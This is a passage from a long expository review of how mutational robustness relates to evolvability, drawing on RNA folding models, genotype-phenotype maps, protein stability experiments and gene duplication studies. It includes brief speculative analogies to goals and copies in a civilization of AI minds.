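In the 2010 model, an adaptable individual is one mutation away from the best phenotype. But adaptation often takes many steps, and a population can run out of beneficial mutations on the way. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin studied this in *Epistasis Increases the Rate of Conditionally Neutral Substitution in an Adapting Population* (2011), using simulated RNA molecules of 72 nucleotides. (Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.) Their populations first evolved under selection for one shape. The target then changed to another shape, 40 editing operations away, and fitness rose by about 10% for each operation that brought a molecule closer to it.

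Many beneficial mutations were available at first, but soon, in over 80% of the populations, no member had one within reach. Most of these populations later became able to adapt again. Over 15,000 generations, lineages that survived to the end passed through a genotype with no beneficial mutations within reach an average of 4.11 times. In 20 populations that the group examined in detail, 55 of the 57 mutations that restored the ability to adapt were neutral rather than harmful.

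Harmful mutations reduced their carriers' fitness by about a tenth or more, so few of these lineages lasted long enough to benefit from a later mutation, which makes that proportion less surprising. Still, the result shows that neutral mutations can help a population adapt when it has no immediate way to improve. In standard theory, neutral mutations become established in a population at the same rate at which they arise. In populations of 5,000, they became established about twice as fast shortly after the target changed, because some of them made a beneficial mutation possible and selection then spread the two together.

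### When one mutation affects many traits

After a useful phenotype first appears, it must also spread, and the waiting time in the 2010 model does not include that step. In two other mathematical models, Rigato found that adaptation requires a critical level of robustness even in an infinite population. One way robustness can help a phenotype spread is by letting fit individuals pass it on intact. This hardly matters in the worked example, because at most one offspring in 1,000 loses the phenotype, but at high mutation rates the losses could outweigh the phenotype's advantage.

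Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects many traits, creates another obstacle. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) simulated populations of 10,000 organisms. Each organism had 10,000 genes that could be on or off, and each gene affected many of the organism's 1,000 traits. Fitness was the share of traits that matched what the environment required. After the environment changed, populations reached the highest fitness when a mutation had about a 99% chance of leaving a given trait unchanged. Fitness dropped sharply on either side of this peak, whereas the paper describes the peak in the 2010 model as broad, between q = 0.2 and q = 0.8.

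The comparison equates the 99% figure with q, but q is the chance that a mutation leaves the whole phenotype unchanged, while 99% is the chance that it leaves any one trait unchanged. In an organism with 1,000 traits, a 99% chance for each means that an average mutation changes ten of them. Almost no mutation would leave all 1,000 unchanged, so this organism has very little robustness as measured by q. The 99% figure shows that when genes affect many traits at once, a mutation can disturb only about one trait in a hundred before adaptation begins to fail. It does not show that complex organisms need twice as much robustness as RNA.

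The peak also has a different cause than in the 2010 model. Jiang and colleagues let some populations accumulate genetic variety for eight million generations before the environment changed, at robustness levels between 99.6% and 99.96% per trait. These populations adapted in much the same way as populations that started with a single genotype, so the stored variety gave them no advantage. High robustness instead limited which phenotypes populations could reach. When robustness was too low, populations improved quickly at first and then stalled, because mutations that improved some traits damaged too many others to spread.

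Jiang and colleagues then made robustness heritable, with eight possible levels. After the environment changed, the lowest level spread first, but the highest later took over permanently. Average fitness stopped rising at about 0.7, while populations held at a suitable intermediate level reached nearly 0.9. Fitness ended up higher when the gene for robustness could recombine with the other genes, so that offspring didn't always inherit them together.

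## Other genotype-phenotype maps: how general the RNA result is

In RNA folding, more robust shapes have more new shapes one mutation away. Biologists have usually found the same pattern when they looked for it in other maps. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it for biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program draws from a few numbers acting as genes. Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, cite earlier studies that found it in protein structures and in the binding of DNA to proteins.

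In some maps, the link between robustness and evolvability is less clear. In the Polyomino map, the genotype describes square tiles that stick together into a cluster, as folded proteins do. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds a positive trend with three tiles but a doubtful one with two, perhaps because that system is so small. In a simplified lattice model of protein folding, every phenotype's evolvability is within 4% of the maximum, so there is hardly any difference for robustness to explain.

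None of these maps shows a clear negative relationship between robustness and evolvability among its phenotypes. But a positive correlation doesn't prove that robustness makes a phenotype evolvable, and it may not hold in comparisons between traits.

### States of one trait and different traits

Theorists have sampled large numbers of random maps in which the genotype and the phenotype are both strings of 0s and 1s. Within a single map, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was mostly positive, as in RNA. When they compared the average robustness and evolvability of different maps, the correlation was negative.

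The four-digit strings show how maps can differ in this way. Suppose the first k digits determine the phenotype, and each combination of them gives a different one. Mutations in the other 4 − k digits are then neutral, while each single mutation in the first k digits gives a different new phenotype.

| Digits that matter (k) | Number of phenotypes | Robustness of each | Evolvability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
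| 1 | 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Each extra phenotype that mutations can reach removes a quarter of the robustness. The networks in the upper rows are larger, but their size doesn't give them access to more phenotypes, because all the genotypes in a network border the same ones.

One interpretation is that robustness and evolvability should be positively correlated among the states of one trait and negatively correlated between traits. Comparing red, blue and white as states of flower colour resembles Wagner's comparison among RNA shapes. Flower colour and leaf shape are different traits, each with its own map from the same genome. If few genes affect colour and many affect leaf shape, colour will tend to be more robust than leaf shape but have fewer alternatives.

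For AI minds, the comparison between traits matters more, because a goal and a method are different traits. Suppose one digit determined the goal and the other three determined the method. The goal would then have a robustness of 3/4 and one alternative, while the method would have a robustness of 1/4 and three alternatives. This arrangement would suit a civilization that wanted fixed goals and changeable methods, but nothing in the random maps makes it more likely than the reverse, with a fragile goal and a rigid method.

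A second objection concerns traits that vary by degree. Two RNA shapes are either the same or different, so it makes sense to count the new ones. Height varies along a scale, so its evolvability is better measured by how far mutations can shift it. Suppose each mutation changes a plant's height by 2 cm. If a buffering mechanism halves every effect, the plant is more robust but needs ten mutations instead of five to become 10 cm taller.

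Having many genotypes for one height doesn't solve this. If each of ten genes adds 2 cm when it is on, there are 252 ways to have five on. A single mutation, switching one gene on or off, can take any of these 252 genotypes to only the same two heights, one 2 cm above and one 2 cm below. For traits on a scale, therefore, the relationship between robustness and evolvability tends to be negative. On this view, Wagner's positive relationship depends on narrow assumptions, some biologically unrealistic.

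### A correlation that random maps also have

Wei and Zhang argue that the positive relationship among the phenotypes of one map is a mathematical fact that needs no biological explanation. Their proof uses a map with K phenotypes and G genotypes, each of which has m neighbours. Phenotype i has gᵢ genotypes, scattered at random.

A neighbour of any genotype has phenotype i with a probability of about gᵢ/G, so this is also the expected robustness of phenotype i. The expected number of single mutations that link phenotype i to another phenotype j is mgᵢgⱼ/G, and the probability that there are none is about e^(−mgᵢgⱼ/G). The expected share of the other phenotypes that border on phenotype i is therefore

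1 − [1/(K − 1)] Σ e^(−mgᵢgⱼ/G),

where the sum runs over all phenotypes j other than i. Both this share and the expected robustness increase with gᵢ, so they increase together.

Wei and Zhang checked the formula on simulated maps with 80 phenotypes. Each genotype was a stretch of eight DNA nucleotides, and each phenotype was the ability to bind to one transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and switches genes on or off. The number of genotypes per phenotype ranged from 15 to 805. According to the formula, a phenotype with 15 genotypes borders on about 91% of the others, and one with 105 genotypes borders on more than 99%. Above 105 genotypes, robustness can keep rising, but evolvability can barely increase.

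When nearly all phenotypes border on one another, counting the phenotypes a network borders on may be less informative than a measure mentioned in *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, the probability that two non-neutral mutations lead to different phenotypes. Suppose 99% of a network's non-neutral mutations produce the same phenotype and the rest are divided evenly among 99 others. The network borders on 100 phenotypes, but two such mutations lead to different phenotypes only about 2% of the time.

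Wei and Zhang then compared measured binding data from mice and yeast with shuffled versions, in which each transcription factor kept its number of binding sequences but the sequences were random. In the mouse data, the largest connected network for a factor contained an average of 81% of its sequences, compared with 1.2% after shuffling. Most factors were more robust and less evolvable in the real map than in the shuffled one. So for a given number of genotypes, clustering them makes a phenotype more robust and less evolvable by Wagner's count.

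The toy map of sixteen strings shows the same effect. Its two blue strings, 1000 and 1001, are neighbours, so blue has a robustness of 1/4. Blue borders five other phenotypes, which gives it an evolvability of 5. If the blue strings were instead 1000 and 1111, and every other string starting with 1 had its own phenotype, blue's robustness would fall to 0 and its evolvability would rise to 7.

In RNA, robustness and evolvability correlate largely because both increase with the number of sequences that fold into a shape. Wei and Zhang also describe a hypothetical map in which the correlation would be negative. In that map, some phenotypes have large connected networks of genotypes, while the genotypes of others are mostly isolated. Wei and Zhang expect such maps to be exceptions.

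However, the count of seven for the separated blue strings includes phenotypes that a lineage could not reach. A lineage at 1000 can't get to 1111 without losing blue on the way, so it can reach only four new phenotypes, compared with five when the blue strings are neighbours. Connecting the strings that share a phenotype reduces the total number of bordering phenotypes but can increase the number available to a lineage that has to keep its phenotype.

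Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, compared maps for RNA folding, lattice proteins and Polyominoes with random maps that had the same number of genotypes per phenotype. Robustness could be many orders of magnitude higher in the realistic maps, high enough for large neutral networks to form. Populations can explore these networks, so Greenbury and colleagues conclude that the clustering of genotypes with the same phenotype increases evolvability.

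They also found two patterns that slow exploration. A new phenotype that occurs once among a genotype's neighbours tends to occur there several times, and genotypes one neutral mutation apart tend to border on similar sets of phenotypes. A third pattern helps exploration, because a sequence that folds has fewer neighbours that don't fold at all than chance would predict. This matters because sequences that don't fold properly make up 85% of the map for RNAs of 12 nucleotides and 98% of the map for lattice proteins of 24 units.

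Wei and Zhang also simulated populations of 100 to see how often a useful phenotype appeared. As in the model by Draghi and colleagues, every phenotype except the starting one was lethal until the environment changed and favoured one of the others. With the mouse data, populations that started with a more robust phenotype tended to produce a larger share of the possible target phenotypes. The rank correlation between robustness and this share was 0.37 within 1,000 generations, 0.45 within 10,000 and 0.49 within a million.

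Wagner's search for a chosen RNA shape showed no such effect of the starting shape, but his sequences could leave their original network before reaching the target shape. In Wei and Zhang's simulation, the population has to keep its phenotype until the target appears, so the surroundings of its own network matter much more.

The simulation also produced very few mutants, about 40 in 10,000 generations with the mouse settings. Draghi and colleagues had found that neutral variety matters most when mutants are few. Their model also predicted that very high robustness would slow adaptation, but Wei and Zhang could not test this because no phenotype in their data was robust enough.

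### Identical spares and partial overlap

The effect of robustness on evolvability also depends on what makes the system robust. *Degeneracy* compares two designs in a simulated system with eight traits and 16 genes. Each gene makes one protein, which can contribute to two traits. In the redundant design, proteins come in sets of identical copies, such as four that all serve traits 1 and 2. In the degenerate design, the proteins' functions overlap only partly, so one protein might serve traits 1 and 2 and another traits 2 and 3. Both designs start with four proteins for each trait.

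A mutation disables one gene. The remaining proteins then shift their activity between the traits they can serve, and the mutation counts as neutral if fitness stays within 5% of its original value. After 300,000 steps of exploration, the degenerate design's neutral network was a little over twice as large as the redundant design's (about 660 genotypes versus 280), but it bordered on about 20 times as many new phenotypes (about 1,900 versus 90).

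Extra genes made both designs more robust and enlarged both networks. Evolvability increased greatly in the degenerate design but hardly at all in the redundant one, so neither robustness nor network size explains the difference.

With partial overlap, spare capacity in one part of a system can help make up for a failure in a distant part. If a protein for trait 1 fails, one that serves traits 1 and 2 can move to trait 1, and one that serves traits 2 and 3 can replace it at trait 2. The effect of the next mutation then depends on which proteins have already failed and how the others have moved. In a redundant set, the proteins are identical, so it makes no difference which one fails, and mutations lead to much the same new phenotypes from different genotypes. A thousand identical copies of one AI mind would be redundant in this way, protecting against the loss of some copies without adding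 new starting points.

Mutations in this model only remove functions, and each of the 1,900 new phenotypes is a system whose fitness has fallen by more than 5%. *Degeneracy* acknowledges that partial overlap creates more ways to fail, but argues that it also creates opportunities for innovation. The model does not test whether any of the new phenotypes would be useful in another environment. It also follows one system at a time, so it leaves out competition within a population.

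### When is a population stuck?

A new phenotype can spread by selection only if it is fitter than the old one. If every phenotype bordering a neutral network is less fit than the network's own, the network is a fitness peak, and a population that cannot move to a less fit phenotype stays there. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) calculated how common such peaks are when each phenotype has a random fitness value, in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*.

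Let ε be the evolvability of a network. The network's own phenotype and the ε phenotypes on its border have ε + 1 fitness values between them, and each of these is equally likely to be the highest. Hence

P(peak) = 1/(ε + 1).

A network with an evolvability of 4 has a 1 in 5 chance of being a peak, and one with an evolvability of 99 has a 1 in 100 chance.

The formula does not include robustness, so a network with an evolvability of 4 has a 20% chance of being a peak whether 10% or 90% of its mutations are neutral. Robust phenotypes are less likely to trap a population only to the extent that they border more phenotypes.

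Srivastava and colleagues tested the formula on nine maps, with 1,000 random fitness assignments for each. The maps covered RNA folding, protein assembly, four lattice protein systems, measured binding between RNA and proteins, and two versions of an abstract map called Fibonacci. The predicted number of peaks closely matched the simulations in all nine.

The number of peaks can be a misleading measure of the risk, because networks differ so much in size. For example, a map might have four networks of 10,000 genotypes and 96 networks of two genotypes, where each large network borders all 99 others and each small one borders only the four large ones. Such a map has about 19 peaks on average, nearly all of them small, but only about 1% of its genotypes lie on a peak. The lattice protein maps also have many peaks that occupy little of the map.

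High evolvability also makes the remaining peaks fitter on average, because a network that borders on 99 phenotypes can be a peak only if it is fitter than all of them. If fitness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average fitness of a peak is (ε + 1)/(ε + 2), where ε is the network's evolvability. This average is 0.83 when ε is 4 and 0.99 when ε is 99.

A large network gains these advantages only if different parts of it border different phenotypes. *Phenotypes can be robust and evolvable if mutations have non-local effects* attributes the positive correlation between robustness and evolvability to mutations that change the constraints on other parts of a sequence. The two versions of the Fibonacci map support this explanation. Their networks are the same sizes, but the version without such mutations has lower evolvability and more genotypes on peaks.

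Assigning fitness at random is a baseline that real organisms are unlikely to match. Bordering phenotypes tend to be similar, and similar phenotypes may have similar fitness. A fit network would then have other fit networks around it, which could make it less likely to be a peak than the formula predicts.

### Paths that a population may never take

A population that isn't stuck at the start may still be unable to reach the fittest phenotype. An accessible path is a series of single mutations in which fitness never falls. In 2022, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert defined a map's navigability as the probability that such a path leads from a random starting point to the fittest phenotype. Srivastava and colleagues report that the 2022 simulations suggested landscapes built on realistic maps are typically highly navigable, and that Greenbury's team attributed this mainly to the abundance of neutral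 mutations.

The nine-map study makes that explanation less certain, because neutral mutations are most abundant in maps that also have large, evolvable networks. The study shows that maps with very low average evolvability are unlikely to be navigable, but it doesn't show that high evolvability guarantees a path. A map may have many paths under a few fitness assignments and none under most others.

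In their review of fitness landscapes, Srivastava and colleagues distinguish whether a path exists from how likely evolution is to follow it. A population may have two fitter phenotypes within reach, one on the way to the highest peak and the other on the way to a lower one. If it moves toward the lower peak, it can end up there even though a path to the highest one existed at the start. The researchers argue that maps of peaks and paths do not, in general, adequately indicate which peaks populations reach, and they propose a measure based on the outcomes of evolution instead.

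A population can also get stuck because the only mutation that would make it fitter is too rare to find. Suppose a network of a million RNA sequences, each 20 nucleotides long, shares one shape, and only one of those sequences can mutate into a fitter shape, through one of its 60 possible mutations. The network is not a peak, since every sequence in it has an accessible path to the fitter shape. But only one mutation in 60 million produces that shape. By Schaper and Louis's formula, a population spread evenly over the network with ten mutations per generation would need about four million generations for a 50% chance of finding it. Such a network is an entropic trap. The population could leave without losing fitness, but it has so many other sequences to wander through that it rarely finds the way out.

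Greater robustness can make this worse if it enlarges the network without adding exits. Like Wagner's count, the formula for peaks misses the problem.

### Reliable expression and access to alternatives

The maps described so far mostly assign one phenotype to each genotype, but chance events in a cell can make the same genotype produce different phenotypes. Penetrance is the probability that a genotype produces a particular phenotype. *Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama, 2026) studies how penetrance relates to a genotype's ability to adapt by mutation when the environment changes.

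They used a model from physics with six elements, each in one of two states. The genotype consists of the 15 interactions between pairs of elements, each favouring either equal or opposite states. The phenotype is the pattern of all six states. The environment specifies a target pattern for three elements, and a genotype's fitness is its probability of producing that target. There are only 32,768 genotypes, so they could calculate each one's probability of producing every phenotype.

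Genotypes with high penetrance tended to lie deep inside the region of high fitness for one environment, so most of their mutants were also fit there. Those with lower penetrance tended to lie near its edge, where mutations could more easily lead to high fitness in another environment. In simulated evolution, stronger noise in a constant environment favoured high penetrance and mutational robustness. Frequent changes of environment favoured genotypes near the edge, which lowered penetrance.

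This result is compatible with the positive correlation in RNA, because Ikeda and colleagues compared individual genotypes, while that correlation concerns whole networks. Wagner had also found a negative relationship for individual genotypes. The result also shows that a population's position within a network matters. If selection for reliability gathers a population in the interior, the many alternatives along the edge are of little immediate use to it.

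The trade-off applies to a trait that has to be reliable now and different later. A civilization of AI minds that never wanted to change its goal could keep that goal deep in the interior without losing anything. It would still face the trade-off with its methods, which have to work reliably until circumstances require new ones.

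## Proteins: stability, strong selection and duplicated genes

In RNA folding, the trait that has to persist is also the one that might change, whereas in proteins the structure has to persist and the function might change. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, and its function, such as speeding up a chemical reaction, usually depends on that structure. A mutation can leave the structure intact and still change the function. A robust structure might therefore make new functions easier to acquire, and researchers have tested this by mutating proteins in the laboratory and measuring what the mutants can do.

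### Why stability to spare helps

A protein stays folded because its folded form has lower free energy than its unfolded forms. The size of this difference is the protein's stability, which biochemists measure in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). In the simplest model, a protein needs a minimum stability to stay folded in the cell, and any stability above that minimum does not affect its function. A mutation that reduces stability by less than this surplus leaves the fold intact, but a larger reduction destroys the fold and, with it, every function, old or new. *Engineering Strategies to Overcome the Stability–Function Trade-Off in Proteins*, a review, calls the protection from this surplus "threshold robustness".

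Most mutations reduce a protein's surplus stability. In *How Protein Stability and New Functions Trade Off*, Tokuriki, Stricher and colleagues (2008) put the share of destabilizing mutations at about 70%. They used a computer program to estimate how 548 mutations affected the stability of 22 enzymes that had acquired new activities, mostly in laboratory experiments. The 246 mutations responsible for the new activities reduced stability by an average of 0.9 kcal/mol, compared with 1.3 for all possible mutations. The other 302, which had accumulated alongside them, reduced it by an average of only 0.4. Of these, 38% increased stability, which may have offset the loss caused by the mutations that produced the new activities.

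Useful mutations therefore destabilize the fold nearly as much as other mutations do. Their true effect may be larger, because the sample contains only mutations that left a working enzyme. The program's estimates for individual mutations are also rough, but the overall distribution shows roughly how much surplus stability helps. About 43% of mutations reduce stability by more than 1 kcal/mol, and 15% reduce it by more than 3. By these figures, a protein with a surplus of 1 kcal/mol keeps its fold after 57% of single mutations, and one with a surplus of 3 keeps it after 85%.

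Natural proteins nevertheless tend to have little stability to spare. Selection for function doesn't favor stability above the minimum, and most mutations reduce stability, so a protein's stability usually drifts towards the lowest tolerable value, as *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* explains. A protein at that level can't tolerate a useful but destabilizing mutation until another mutation, neutral when it occurs, has made the fold more stable. Bloom, Arnold and Adami simulated a protein in *Stability and the Evolvability of Function in a Model Protein* and found that the need to stay folded limits how fast a function can evolve, even when stability and function don't conflict physically.

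### A stable enzyme and a marginal one

Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006), in *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, compared two variants of cytochrome P450 BM3, an enzyme that adds oxygen to fatty acids. One was marginally stable, and the other was a more stable descendant of it, selected in the laboratory for heat resistance. The two variants differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and had nearly the same activity on every compound tested.

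The researchers mutated both genes under identical conditions, with an average of 4.5 nucleotide changes per gene, and sequenced 41 mutants to check that the two sets had similar mutations. They then tested the mutants for activity on five other compounds, including the drugs naproxen and propranolol. A mutant counted as improved if it gained a new activity or was at least 50% more active than its parent. For each parent, they ran 8,160 tests, each of one mutant on one compound.

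| | Marginal enzyme | Stable enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which half the protein loses its structure in ten minutes | 47 °C | 62 °C |
| Share of 522 mutants that still folded well | 33% | 61% |
| Improved mutants | 4 | 13 |
| Largest drop in that temperature among improved mutants | 3 °C | 14 °C |

The counts of improved mutants are small. If both enzymes were equally likely to produce them, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty.

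Stronger evidence comes from putting the same mutation into both enzymes. Naproxen carries a negative charge, which probably keeps it out of the enzyme's water-repelling pocket. One mutation placed a positively charged amino acid in the pocket, which let the stable enzyme act on naproxen but lowered its heat tolerance by 8 °C. In the marginal enzyme, the same mutation left only misfolded, inactive protein. Another mutation gave the stable enzyme activity on a different compound but lowered its heat tolerance by 7 °C, and it also prevented the marginal enzyme from folding. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues took a mutation with little effect on stability from an improved mutant of the marginal enzyme and found that it slightly improved both enzymes.

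These exchanges show that spare stability can determine whether a useful mutation works at all. They involve only a few mutations in one enzyme, so they don't show how often this happens. The experiment also covers a single round of mutation, so it measures the supply of improved mutants rather than how fast a population adapts.

The experiment also leaves open whether extra stability helps proteins tolerate useful mutations in particular, or only mutations in general. The stable enzyme had 1.8 times as many folded mutants but more than three times as many improved ones, which would make sense if useful mutations were unusually destabilizing. When Bloom and colleagues simulated a simplified protein, extra stability raised the share of folded mutants from 35% to 46% and the number of improved mutants from 15 to 56. They considered the simulation too crude and the laboratory counts too small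 to settle the question. Later estimates by Tokuriki and colleagues suggest that useful mutations are no more destabilizing than average, which favours the simpler explanation that stability only raises tolerance of mutations in general.

The P450 result looks like the reverse of Wagner's finding that more robust individual RNA sequences had fewer new shapes next to them, because the two studies counted different things. Wagner counted replacements for the robust trait itself, the RNA's shape. In the P450 experiment, the robust trait is the protein's fold, and the new activities depend on keeping it.

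The same may have happened in nature. According to *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes*, one family of P450s began with highly heat-stable ancestors, whose descendants specialized in different subsets of foreign chemicals. But the ancestors already acted weakly on many of these chemicals, so their stability may not be the only reason their descendants diversified.

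Stability doesn't help every protein evolve. Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022), in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, report that seven of eight stable variants of a virus protein acquired a new function more slowly than unstable ones. A theoretical paper, *Factors controlling protein evolvability, at the molecular scale* (2025), states that stability promotes protein evolution but describes the role of robustness as unresolved.

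### Strong selection for an old colour

Selection for heat resistance is a laboratory technique. Selection for a protein's ordinary function could also make it more robust and so more evolvable, because strong selection may favour mutations that improve folding. But strong selection also removes slightly harmful variants that could be steps towards a new function. In earlier experiments, researchers let an enzyme that protects bacteria from the antibiotic ampicillin accumulate mutations while it kept that function. Resistance to another antibiotic then evolved faster.

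In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) compared strong and weak selection. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and ran four rounds of mutation and selection for yellow light. Under strong selection, only about the brightest 20% of cells survived each round. Under weak selection, every cell that glowed above the background level survived. A third treatment had no selection, and each treatment had four populations. They then selected all the populations for green light for four more rounds, keeping only about the top 0.01% of cells. The gene acquired an average of 0.84 amino acid changes per round.

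During the first four rounds, yellow light increased by 92.5% under strong selection and fell below 5% of its original level without selection. The weakly selected populations accumulated more mutations and more genetic diversity than the strongly selected ones, but the strongly selected populations evolved green light fastest. They were brighter in green after each of the first two rounds of selection for it, and their peak emission shifted from yellow to green sooner. The weakly selected populations did better than the unselected ones.

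Two mutations caused the change of colour in all the populations. When selection for green began, both were less common in the populations that had been under strong selection. They then spread faster in those populations because the proteins that carried them could better tolerate other mutations. A protein had a 53% chance of acquiring at least one new mutation in each round, and all other mutations together were 412 times as common as the two colour mutations. A protein with a colour mutation therefore usually had several others, most of them nearly neutral or harmful.

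Five mutations that help the protein fold correctly had become more common under strong selection. When Zheng and colleagues randomly mutated the populations again after the first four rounds, the share of cells that still glowed yellow was 1.24 times as high in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 13 times as high as in those that had evolved without selection. The mutations seem to work mainly by increasing the amount of protein that folds initially. Differences in heat resistance appeared only above 65 °C, far above the 37 °C at which the bacteria grew.

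Better folding could also have helped by making cells brighter, so Zheng and colleagues tried to separate this effect from robustness. Without further mutations, one of the folding mutations produced 6.7% more green-glowing cells than the original protein. After the researchers randomly mutated both versions, the advantage rose to 39%. This increase, about 83% of the final advantage, came from robustness. Across the five folding mutations, robustness accounted for an average of over 75% of the advantage.

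That percentage refers to the number of glowing cells, not to how much faster the populations evolved. The strongly selected populations also started the second phase with fewer harmful mutations. For example, mutations that cut the protein short were 2.1 times rarer than under weak selection. So robustness is a likely cause of their faster adaptation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference it explains. A cleaner test would be to add the folding mutations to one of two otherwise identical populations.

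The benefit also differs from the one in the 2010 model by Draghi and colleagues, where robustness helps a population accumulate varied genotypes before the environment changes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the most diverse populations did not evolve fastest. Robustness helped mainly after a colour mutation had appeared, because it kept further mutations from ruining the protein. Rigato's models include such a benefit, which should be largest when mutations are frequent. Zheng and colleagues needed a high mutation rate to observe evolution in the laboratory, and they leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at low rates.

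The experiment shows that a new trait can still evolve after strict selection to preserve an old one, even though that selection reduces variety. Yellow and green light both require a correctly folded protein, so selection for yellow also improved the folding that green needed. A new trait that required worse folding would not have benefited. The experiment did not test whether a protein can keep its old trait while gaining another, because nothing preserved the yellow light during selection for green.

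### One gene or two

A cell with a second copy of a gene might be able to do both. In his 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, Susumu Ohno proposed that one copy could continue the old function while the spare accumulated "formerly forbidden mutations" and eventually acquired a new function. But mutations that break a gene are much more common than mutations that give it a new use. The spare may stop working before it becomes useful, a problem biologists call Ohno's dilemma.

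In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal in *E. coli* with a fluorescent protein that emits both green and blue light. They put two copies of its gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and arranged them so that the number of copies could not change. The control plasmid also had two copies, but three amino acid changes had disabled one. Both plasmids were therefore the same size, and cells with either one made the same amount of protein.

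The group evolved 36 populations for five rounds, with three populations for each combination of plasmid and selection regime. The six regimes included selection for green light, blue light, both, and neither. Selection was weak in the first round, when 60% of cells survived, and very strong in the last three, when 0.01% survived each round. Each round introduced about two amino acid changes per gene. The main analysis covers selection for green light.

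Two copies did make the function more robust. If a copy survives a round of mutation with probability p, and the copies fail independently, at least one of them survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)².

A single copy survived with a probability of about 0.26, so the formula predicts that 45% of cells with two copies would still glow. The measured figure was 41%. In the second round, 36% of cells with two copies still glowed after mutation, compared with 18.4% of those with one. The difference disappeared from the third round onwards.

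The populations with two working copies were also more diverse. After the first round, they had an average of 0.83 amino acid changes per gene, compared with 0.46 in the working copy of the control populations. This difference was statistically significant only in the first two rounds. Pairs of genes from the same population also differed more from each other, and this difference was significant in rounds 1, 3 and 4. Brightness also varied more from cell to cell.

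This extra diversity did not speed up adaptation. Cells with two copies were brighter in green throughout, but they had started about 1.5 times as bright because two working genes make more working protein. Relative to their starting brightness, the single-copy populations were ahead in rounds 1, 2 and 5, with no significant difference in rounds 3 and 4.

Many spare copies had stopped working. Mihajlovic and colleagues could switch on each copy separately, and they tested about 300 variants per round. After one round, 38% of cells had an inactive copy, and after four rounds, 81% did. An inactive copy can accumulate mutations freely, so some of the measured diversity was probably in nonworking copies. The researchers couldn't determine how much, because they couldn't tell from the DNA sequences alone which copies worked.

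The task may also have been too easy for a spare copy to help. Two single mutations each greatly increased green light. Both appeared in the first round with either plasmid, in populations of more than 10,000 cells with a high mutation rate. A spare copy might matter more if a new function required several mutations together. Some useful combinations appeared earlier with two copies. For example, one pair of mutations exceeded a frequency of 1% in all the two-copy populations by round 3, but not until round 4 in the single-copy populations.

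One reviewer raised another version of Ohno's hypothesis in the comments published with the paper by Mihajlovic and colleagues. A single gene may be unable to perform both the old and new functions well, so two copies could reach a better final result even if they didn't get there faster. Selection for green and blue light together came closest to testing this, because mutations that increase green light tend to reduce blue. The researchers expected each copy to specialize in a different colour, but found no such specialization in cells where both copies worked.

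Fixing the number of copies separated the effect of a spare gene from that of producing more protein, but it also meant the experiment could not test one possible solution to Ohno's dilemma. Tomanek (2024) points out in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma* that natural duplicates can recombine, which may rapidly increase their number. If a gene already performs the new function weakly, extra copies increase that function, so selection keeps them while they improve. The experiment is therefore evidence against redundancy alone speeding up adaptation, at least for this protein, but not against gene duplication in general doing so.

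### What each kind of spare protects

Spare stability raises p, the chance that a gene copy still works after mutation. It does so for every copy, including one that has just acquired a useful mutation. A spare gene leaves p unchanged and protects only the function the copies share. If a cell had two genes for the marginally stable P450 and one acquired the naproxen mutation, the other would preserve the old activity, but the mutated enzyme would still misfold. This may help explain why robustness accompanied faster adaptation in the yellow protein but not in the duplicated gene.

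When a protein must lose its old function to gain a new one, a spare copy of the gene can help where stability can't. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, note that support for this comes largely from studies that reconstruct ancestral genes. AI minds could do the same by keeping one mind unchanged while modifying a copy. An exact backup would not decay as the spare genes did, but it wouldn't make the modified mind work.

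The two kinds of protection also differ in how long they last. Selection acts on a protein's folding whenever the cell depends on that protein, but it may not act on the loss of a spare gene. In the *E. coli* experiment, the spare copies failed while a mutation that increases the share of correctly folded protein spread in both single-copy and two-copy populations. Robustness rose in both from about the third round, but it did not rise without selection for light.

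Selection can preserve a spare gene if losing it does harm, which may happen because the extra protein is useful or because a broken copy interferes with the working one. Li and colleagues describe a study of a protein that works in groups of four. In that study, about 6% of harmful mutations in one gene copy also disrupted the other. Selection removes such mutations even though an intact copy remains, which can keep both copies working for longer than Ohno's dilemma suggests.

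## RNA viruses and self-copying programs

In the protein experiments, researchers mutated one gene and left the rest of the cell alone. When a whole organism copies itself inaccurately, mutations can occur anywhere, including in the genes it needs for reproduction. RNA viruses are especially inaccurate. *Costs and Benefits of Mutational Robustness in RNA Viruses* (Stern, Bianco and colleagues, 2014) puts their error rate at between one per genome copied and one per hundred genomes. Self-copying computer programs make errors at whatever rate the researcher chooses. The main experiments on both measure robustness by how much fitness (the rate at which an organism reproduces) falls when mutations occur, not by the share of mutations that are neutral.

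### Heat tolerance in the virus phi6

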